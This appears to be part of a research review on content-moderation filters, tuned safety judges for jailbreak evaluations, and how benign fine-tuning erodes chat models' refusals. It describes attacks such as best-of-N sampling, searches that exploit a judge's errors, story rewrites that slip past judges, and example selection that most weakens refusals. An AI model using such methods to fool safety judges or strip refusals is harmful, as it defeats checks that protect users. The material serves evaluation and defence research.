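For the last row, the team merged the weights of the two tuned versions with those of an ordinary chat model. The version trained on generated data flagged too much, and merging restored all of the lost precision but lowered recall somewhat.

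On public tests of text safety, Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 0.849, the same as the 20-billion-weight gpt-oss-safeguard. On images it averaged 0.838, compared with 0.776 for the next best model. On the team's own test of adaptability, which used a separate taxonomy and different language models to write the examples, it scored 0.913, below gpt-oss-safeguard's 0.941.

The adaptability test can't measure how often the model flags harmless text, because every text that should get a "no" describes some other harm. Majumdar and colleagues found that the model flagged 34% of random Bluesky posts. It was also trained mostly on short questions, while a platform's policy can run to thousands of words, with many exceptions. CoPE's training policies list exceptions explicitly, which may prepare it better for such policies.

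### Do they replace a classifier trained for one policy?

The case for replacing single-policy classifiers is that retraining them is slow. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that models like CoPE turn moderation from a machine-learning problem into a writing problem, which many more people can work on. A small community could enforce its own rules without collecting thousands of labeled examples.

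OpenAI makes a more modest claim for gpt-oss-safeguard, recommending it for new or changing harms, subtle subjects, teams with too few examples, and cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. It says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that training one may be worth the time for complex risks, but it gives no figures.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, November 2026) describes a classifier tuned for a single policy with 14 categories of harm. It was trained on 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 that a larger model had scored. The classifier doesn't read a policy when it runs, while the other models in the table had the same policy in their prompts. The test set contains 3,195 requests to chatbots and 4,338 answers. "Caught" means the share of harmful items a model flags when its threshold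 is set to flag at most 5% of safe ones.

| Filter | F1, requests | F1, answers | Caught, requests | Caught, answers | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 0.888 | 0.890 | 79% | 93% | 1.0 |
| Shieldstral | 0.735 | 0.710 | 40% | 66% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.765 | 0.679 | 66% | 35% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.747 | 0.647 | 62% | 31% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 0.885 | 0.803 | 47% | 31% | 5.3 |
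| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 0.861 | 0.786 | 66% | 40% | 14.2 |

This supports OpenAI's statement, but the company Reflection made both the winning classifier and the test. The classifier's lead on requests was smaller on public benchmarks, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy. It led the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard by about 5 points, compared with 12 on Reflection's test, and Shieldstral by about 7, compared with 15. With the removed items included, it was level with Shieldstral, though the benchmarks' labels followed other organizations' policies.

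The results also weaken the case for special tuning. With the policy in their prompts, the general models DeepSeek and Qwen had higher F1 scores than any of the filters tuned to follow policies. The general models are newer and need more computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Still, a team that can afford a recent general model should test it first.

*BELLS-O* (2026), a separate comparison of filters, found a similar result for standard harms. Across its 11 categories of harmful chatbot answers, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 89% on average, compared with 95% for the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed taxonomy. For answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 97%, while its base model detected 67%. These figures do not account for false alarms.

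None of these tests measures how well a policy-following model adapts when the rules change, which is its main advantage. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes data that could test this. Twenty professional moderators labelled social media posts under a policy and marked which ones a new exception would permit, so researchers can score the same filters before and after the change.

The two kinds of model can also be used together. Several language models produced the labels for Reflection's classifier by applying the written policy, and those labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. A platform could therefore start with a policy-following model, revise the rules until they work, and then train a cheaper classifier on the model's verdicts. Judging by the figures, training the classifier makes sense when the policy is stable and traffic is heavy,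 but when a harm is new or the rules change often, waiting for a classifier could do more damage than losing a few points of F1.

### What reasoning adds

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the value of reasoning by switching it on and off in one model, NVIDIA's guard model, which was tuned from Google's Gemma 3 4B. The training data included reasoning written by a much larger model and shortened by another model. The table gives F1 on custom policies from two public benchmarks, DynaGuardrail (the first four rows) and CoSA.

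| Policy | Direct verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Reasoning helped in five cases and hurt in three, and the average was 0.85 with or without it. A direct verdict took about 33 milliseconds on the DynaGuardrail policies. Reasoning takes longer because the model writes more tokens, so Singh and colleagues recommend direct verdicts where speed matters and reasoning for audits.

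More reasoning seems to help gpt-oss-safeguard-20b catch more harmful content. When Ovalle and colleagues raised its effort from low to high, it wrote 1,758 tokens per item instead of 146 and used twice the compute. It caught 66% of harmful requests instead of 41%, with at most 5% of safe requests flagged, and 35% of harmful answers instead of 26%. The two runs used different versions of the serving software, which may explain some of the gain. Qwen3.8-27B caught only 40% of harmful answers at its highest effort, compared with 57% at low effort.

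One reason is that a model that reasons before giving a verdict usually assigns it a probability close to 0 or 1. The scores therefore do little to separate doubtful flags from clear ones, and raising the threshold discards real violations along with false alarms. When the limit on false alarms fell from 10% to 5%, the share of harmful answers that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught at high effort dropped from 67% to 35%, while the share Reflection's classifier caught dropped from 98% to 93%.

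Written reasoning can still help a moderator see why a filter flagged a post, or help a policy writer find an unclear clause. But OpenAI didn't directly train the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard and warns that the reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy, so a moderator has to check it against the policy.

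## Tuned models as judges in safety evaluations

Researchers also use tuned models as judges, which mark another model's answers in a safety test. A typical test sends a chatbot harmful requests, often disguised with jailbreaks, and reports the attack success rate, the share of requests that the chatbot answers instead of refusing. These tests produce far too many answers for people to mark. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) covers 2,455,391 answers, and its automatic judging flagged only 5,502 for a human check. The published score is therefore based on the judge's verdicts and includes its errors.

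### How a judge's errors change the score

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the harmful answers and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so the test reports that 13.5% of the answers are harmful when the true figure is 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, the reported share is

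p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

A larger test doesn't remove this error. The same judge would report these figures for four different chatbots:

| Truly harmful | Reported as harmful |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% |

The judge makes safe chatbots look worse than they are and very unsafe ones look better. If a developer cut the true rate of unsafe responses from 10% to 2%, the reported rate would fall by only half.

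Anyone who knows r and f can solve the formula for the true share:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges. Researchers need a sample of human-labelled answers to estimate r and f.

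*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can also mislead. If a weak judge has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, the formula divides by the difference, 0.2, so a two-point error in the reported share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. The judge's error rates can also differ between chatbots. If the false-positive rate in the earlier example were 8% on a new chatbot's answers, the correction would give 13.2% instead of 10%.

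Real errors can be much larger than in the example. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the models' average vulnerability on 1,148 answers was 0.477 according to the judge's labels and 0.301 according to human labels. The judge misclassified 212 refusals as compliance and 10 compliant answers as refusals, so its recall was about 97% and its false-positive rate was about 26%.

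### The judges of HarmBench and StrongREJECT

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) released a set of harmful requests together with a tuned judge. They wanted a judge that anyone could download and keep, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model. Their rules count an answer as harmful when the chatbot clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if, for example, the malicious code it writes doesn't run.

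One safety judge is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4 in 15 rounds. In each round, GPT-4 and the current judge both labelled 10,000 to 15,000 answers from various chat models. The answers on which they disagreed were added to the training data, and a fresh copy of Llama 2 was tuned on everything collected so far. The training data therefore concentrated on cases that earlier versions of the judge had got wrong.

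HarmBench's tuned judge matched human labels on 93.2% of about 600 answers, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 with a prompt from an earlier paper and 66.9% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard did badly partly because it checks whether a text is unsafe, while HarmBench's judge checks whether the answer carries out the request. On requests paired with harmful answers to unrelated requests, Llama Guard was right 73% of the time and HarmBench's judge 93%.

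The lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence that tuning helps, because the earlier paper's GPT-4 prompt didn't include HarmBench's rules. The team produced the training labels with its own GPT-4 prompts, which did include them. It had also adjusted these prompts on the same 600 answers, so 93.2% is probably a little high.

Some attacks use a judge while they search for a prompt that works, and they can exploit the judge's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a second judge for attackers to use during the search. On the labelled answers, the main judge made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 in common. Independent judges would share only three or four errors, so an attack that fools one of these judges has a good chance of fooling the other. The overlap may arise because both judges learned from GPT-4's labels. Mazeika and colleagues still considered the two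 distinct enough.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker. Their judge decides whether the chatbot refused (1 or 0), and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal and a willing but meaningless answer both score 0. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini with these instructions, then used its scores on about 15,000 answers to tune Gemma 2B. The tuning took six hours on one graphics card. They compared both models with older judges on 1,361 answers, using the median of five people's ratings as the correct score. "Average error" in the table is the average distance from that score.

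| Judge | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers with some harm |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.077 | 0.196 |
| StrongREJECT, tuned Gemma 2B | 0.084 | 0.244 |
| HarmBench, tuned Llama 2 13B | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| PAIR, an older judging prompt | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4 Judge, an older judging prompt | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.580 | 0.372 |

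The tuned 2B model did nearly as well as the much larger model it learned from. The older prompts did far worse, so clear instructions seem to have mattered more than tuning. The tuned judges were more accurate than the older prompts on harmless answers, but not on answers with some harm in them.

Tuning didn't save much money or time either. The prompted version could grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests for less than a dollar, and the two versions ran at about the same speed. The better reason to use the tuned version is that its weights never change.

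### Four tuned judges on each other's tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested whether tuned judges work outside the task they were tuned for. They used four judges, each with 7 or 13 billion weights, that rate the general quality of answers. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus grades a single answer, and Auto-J can do both. Each judge came with its own test. The table's first three columns show the percentage of correct choices between two answers, and the last shows the correlation with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect.

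| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The tuned judges came close to GPT-4 on their own tests, and Prometheus clearly beat it. However, GPT-4 produced the reference verdicts for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests, as well as those judges' training labels. A high score on those tests shows that a judge learned to imitate the grading of an earlier version of GPT-4, not that it judges well. GPT-4 beat every tuned judge on the two tests with human labels.

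Prometheus did very badly when it had to choose between two answers. When the researchers had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its score on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from the unfamiliar format.

The tuned judges also tended to choose answers that only looked better. Huang and colleagues used four sets of paired answers in which the wrong answer was, for instance, longer or more fluent. The tuned judges chose correctly in 17% to 47% of cases, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4 and 50% for random guessing. On a safety test where the task was to pick the safer of two answers, GPT-4 was right 98.8% of the time, Auto-J 86.9%, JudgeLM 82.5% and PandaLM 57.0%.

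The researchers conclude that tuning turned these models into "task-specific classifiers", which reproduce one kind of verdict and no longer follow general instructions. To test this, they trained three models on the same judging data: a 7-billion-weight language model that wrote its verdict, the same model with a scoring layer, and DeBERTa, an encoder about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's test they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. Their verdicts also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4's. The larger models' general language ability added almost nothing, as one would expect if all three had learned the same narrow task.

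The evidence that the judges had stopped following instructions is more mixed. Auto-J and Prometheus spotted factual errors and toxic messages about as well with their usual prompts as with prompts written for those tasks, which suggests that they were not following the new instructions. But on the safety test, a prompt written for the task raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the instructions did affect its judgments there. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%, but it also cut GPT-4's from 76% to 65%.

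All four judges were fine-tuned from 2023 Llama models, and each had learned only one or two grading formats. The policy-following filters in the previous section were trained on many policies and did adapt to new ones, so narrow training data probably explains much of what Huang and colleagues found.

One proposal is to keep the tuned judge but send GPT-4 the half of the cases where the judge is least confident. On the safety test, this raised JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.8% to 96.4%, at half the cost of using GPT-4 for every case. Sending a random half would have given about 90.8%, so choosing the uncertain cases accounts for roughly 40% of the gain.

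### Changes of style, attack and language

A safety judge has to label answers produced by chatbots and attacks that didn't exist when its developers trained it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how much an answer's style affects a judge's labels. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers as bullet points, as news and as stories. People gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each tuned judge missed.

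| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

HarmBench's judge would make a chatbot that wrapped harmful instructions in stories look safer than one that listed them. Not every tuned judge has this weakness. Llama Guard 3 missed almost nothing in any style, though its false alarms on stories rose from 6 to 9. The sample is small, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Eiras and colleagues also found that adding harmless text around a harmful answer could completely mislead some judges.

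*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four tuned judges, including HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3, on answers from four chatbots under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right less than 60% of the time on average. But the sample contained only answers that StrongREJECT's tuned judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test, and that judge had misclassified every harmless answer in it. The result shows that tuned judges do badly on difficult cases, not that they guess at random in general.

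The same data are more damaging for StrongREJECT's judge. Of the 6,642 answers it had flagged, people rated only 1,437 as harmful, a precision of about 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but it also notes that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.)

False alarms especially inflate the scores of attacks that try many times. One attack, best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge's false-positive rate is only 0.1% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless answers is

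1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In one of the paper's comparisons, multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision changed best-of-N's ranking from strongest attack to weakest.

Language is another source of error. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven automated judges on 37,660 answers to Chinese requests. On disguised requests, no judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate. All seven missed more harmful answers when the request used an acrostic.

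### Different judges on identical answers

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers from two Llama chatbots. A person had labelled 48 of those answers (4.6%) as successful attacks. The last column of the table is calculated from the errors the paper reports.

| Judge | Missed, of 48 | Wrongly flagged, of 992 | Reported success rate |
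|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, tuned | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |

Llama Guard's estimate of the attack success rate is nearly twice HarmBench's. OpenAI's filter comes closer to the true rate than Llama Guard. It missed almost three quarters of the successful attacks, but its false alarms happened to offset the misses. HarmBench's judge missed 44% of the successful attacks, yet it agreed with the human rater on 97% of the answers because most were easy refusals.

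The choice of judge could even change which model appeared safer. HarmBench's judge found a higher rate of successful attacks on Llama 2 (4.4%) than on Llama 3 (1.9%), while OpenAI's filter found a lower rate on Llama 2 (3.5%) than on Llama 3 (7.7%). Human labelers found little difference between the two models. Most of the successful attacks on Llama 3 that HarmBench's judge missed involved fake news or fake reviews, and most of the OpenAI filter's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

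GPT-4o, prompted with written criteria, agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa calculated from the errors in the table is about 0.79 for Llama Guard and 0.65 for HarmBench's judge. One of the researchers produced all the human labels, so the small gap between GPT-4o and Llama Guard means little.

### What current evaluations use

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models, collected in June 2025. Of these, 39 used classifiers, most often Llama Guard, 35 used prompted judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases, and 13 used human labels. Many papers combined several methods. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, say that general models are now the most common safety judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes their popularity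 to flexible instructions.

Some recent evaluations use several judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results under more than one judge because the judges' verdicts are only moderately correlated. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes the majority vote of three prompted models, which all agreed on only about 22% of answers. A vote can't correct errors that the judges share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

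Prompted judges also have weaknesses, and their verdicts can depend on how the prompt is worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the same answers with 12 differently worded prompts that shared one definition of harm. For the chatbot DeepSeek V3, the share of answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation probably came from requests for copyrighted text, where the rate across all six chatbots varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. For copyright, HarmBench checks whether the answer contains the protected text instead of using its tuned judge.

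Without tuning, small general models can fail badly as judges. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, used Llama-3.1-8B to sort 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. It labelled none of them as compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 that way. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers, because most were clear refusals. Counting how often a judge uses each label would reveal this failure without human labels.

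A general judge may not apply new rules either. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges, three of them tuned for safety, definitions of harm that differed from the usual ones. Most kept judging by the usual standard, so replacing a tuned judge with a general one may not help when the rules change.

A tuned judge makes the most sense when a team runs the same test repeatedly. The team can keep the weights and the prompt fixed and run the judge on its own computers, without sending harmful text to another company. But the judge's error rates can still change when the answers it grades change. Fine-tuning a chat model can change its style as well as its safety, which is one reason fine-tuned models' safety scores can be unstable. A team that compares a model before and after fine-tuning therefore needs human labels for answers from both versions.

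## Chat models that stop refusing after training on harmless data

Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless examples can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and then sent them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers rated 5.

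| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

For Llama 2, the researchers used the officially recommended training settings, so an ordinary developer could have got the same result without noticing. A company that tunes a chatbot for schools, for example, may assume that the original safety training still works. (People can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, which takes little data or money. Training on insecure code, which can cause misconduct in unrelated answers, is a separate problem.)

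Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or thousands of helpful answers might teach it to put helpfulness above caution. They didn't test which was right, but later experiments mostly provide evidence against forgetting.

### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that chat models can stop refusing after very little training on harmless data. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: the model as released, one further trained on 256 safety examples, and one further trained on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then trained each version on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs in batches of 20, which is only 25 updates to the weights.

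The table shows the attack success rate on the benchmark from Qi and colleagues, averaged over two training runs, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. "Full" means full fine-tuning.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
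| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The extra safety training produced a perfect score before fine-tuning but little protection afterwards. The versions trained on 256 safety examples ended up less safe under full fine-tuning than the models as released. Training on 10,000 safety examples helped Llama somewhat but not Qwen. Fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples gave similar results, with rates between 64.5% and 79.6%.

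Other abilities declined less. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. To compare refusals with another recently trained skill, the researchers fine-tuned both models on science questions and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen.

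These losses are substantial for Llama, although Guo and colleagues describe them as mild. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost almost a third of its lead over guessing in 25 updates. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, barely above chance. With LoRA, it still scored 68.2% after 100 examples. The full fine-tuning therefore damaged the model in general, and few companies would release a chatbot in that state.

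### Why the refusals disappear

Part of the explanation is that a refusal depends heavily on its opening words. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. These tokens influence what follows, so a refusal is by far the most likely continuation after "I can't", while instructions are more likely after "1. Plan". Answers in an instruction data set usually start directly with the requested content, so training on them can also change how the model begins its answers to harmful requests.

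Guo and colleagues tested this by making the damaged Llama models start every answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry", without retraining them. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The researchers conclude that the safety training survives inside the model. The test is better evidence that the opening words matter than that the training survives, because even a model without safety training would often continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal.

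Stronger evidence against forgetting comes from the models' activations. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. They measured activations at the last token of the request, where the model has processed the whole question, and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow the request, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

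They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

Fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. In those 84, the median d′ at the end of the request was 1.03 times its original value, so the probe separated the two kinds of request as well as before. Just before the answer, the median d′ fell to 0.38 times its original value. In the other 54 versions, it was 1.01 times the original at the end of the request and 0.87 times just before the answer.

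One test request was for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama 3.1 just before the model answered. After the model was trained on Alpaca, the request scored 0.52, and the model wrote a plan for the robbery. After the model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the request scored 1.01, and the model still refused.

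The fine-tuned models could therefore still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the difference affected their answers less. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *DataShield* by comparing activations from answers that comply with those from answers that refuse. However, a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusals. The request reading was also less well preserved on questions from unfamiliar sources, where d′ fell to 84% of its original value in the versions that refused less.

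Guo and colleagues place the damage in the model's last layers, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured how sensitive a refusal's probability is to small changes in the weights. If g is the gradient of log p(refusal | request) for one block of weights, their measure, sharpness, is the average of (v · g)², maximized over all unit vectors v. After training on the 100 examples, sharpness in the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before for refusals but only 1.2 times as high for science answers. They take this to mean that the weights controlling refusal had become fragile. But gradients of this kind also grow as the probability falls. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p, which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Sharpness would therefore tend to be higher in any model that had become less likely to refuse,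 whatever the reason.

They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. However, a model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from those activations, so this result would be close to 100% wherever the damage was.

### Harmless examples that do more damage than others

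Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, cite earlier work that found the worst effects from examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. One explanation is that these examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. If training takes a small step of size η to reduce the loss on a harmless example, L_b, the loss on a harmful example, L_h, changes by about

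ΔL_h ≈ −η (∇L_h · ∇L_b)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive. The step then also reduces the loss on the harmful example, which makes the model more likely to give the harmful answer.

Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful examples. After training on them, the released Llama model had an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%, but on the version with 10,000 safety examples it led to a higher attack success rate than random selection (70.6% against 63.4%). Avoiding the riskiest examples reduced the damage in most cases, but refusals still fell sharply.

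Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They first calculated a compliance direction v, the difference between a model's average activations on answers that comply with harmful requests and on answers that refuse them. They then scored each training example by

score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

where h stands for the average activations over an answer. A high score means that the example pulls the model towards compliance. To save computing time, they used the activations at the end of the prompt as a stand-in for the model's own answer.

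Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 Dolly examples chosen in three ways, then tested it on plainly harmful requests. The original model answered 11.0% of these requests. It answered 21.5% after training on random examples, 84.8% after training on the highest-scoring ones, and 3.3% after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Selection worked much better here than it did for Guo and colleagues, possibly because of the training method. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues trained every weight, which may have done so much damage that the choice of examples mattered less.

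The score compares the new answer with what the model would have written, and an experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. It lost far less safety than when they trained it on the data sets' answers, using the same questions and procedure. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it would have refused can weaken its refusals in general.

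### Scores that change from run to run

The size of the loss also depends on chance and on how researchers measure it. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times on each of two data sets, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They sent each model 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests.

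Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results. When the researchers sampled answers with some randomness, as most chatbots do, one model refused a request to insult Asian students on one attempt and wrote xenophobic remarks on another. More randomness raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Fine-tuned models varied more between tests than the originals did.

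The average increase in this study is harder to interpret than the variation. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without that training. If the researchers used those versions, the models refused fewer requests before fine-tuning, and some of the rise in harmful answers may have come from the models learning to follow instructions.

Cao and colleagues started from models with full chat training and found similar variation. Three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 percentage points in compliance with harmful requests, and by as much as 26. A team that trains one model with a safety remedy and one without can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the remedy.

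The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 8B model trained on maths problems became safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. A small Llama model trained on Alpaca produced fewer harmful answers over time according to Llama Guard 3, but complied with more requests according to a different judge.

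Llama Guard also made a more basic error when it labelled many single-letter answers unsafe, even though a letter alone can't help anyone do harm. The answers came from Qwen3-4B, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained on multiple-choice science questions. After this training, the model began to answer harmful requests with single letters too. At the setting with the best science accuracy, the share of answers Llama Guard labelled harmful had risen from 27.0% to 48.7%. The model had lost its ability to hold a conversation, but the scores made it look less safe. The researchers recommend checking whether answers are coherent before trusting a safety score.

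### How much the training settings explain

Guo and colleagues' results show that the training method matters. With the same 100 examples and the same judge, the released Llama model answered 75.4% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 2.4% after LoRA. Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA on this model, with 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered on the same benchmark fell slightly, from 7.9% to 5.2%. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a higher learning rate (the size of each update) and smaller batches generally did more damage, but training for more epochs didn't always increase the damage.

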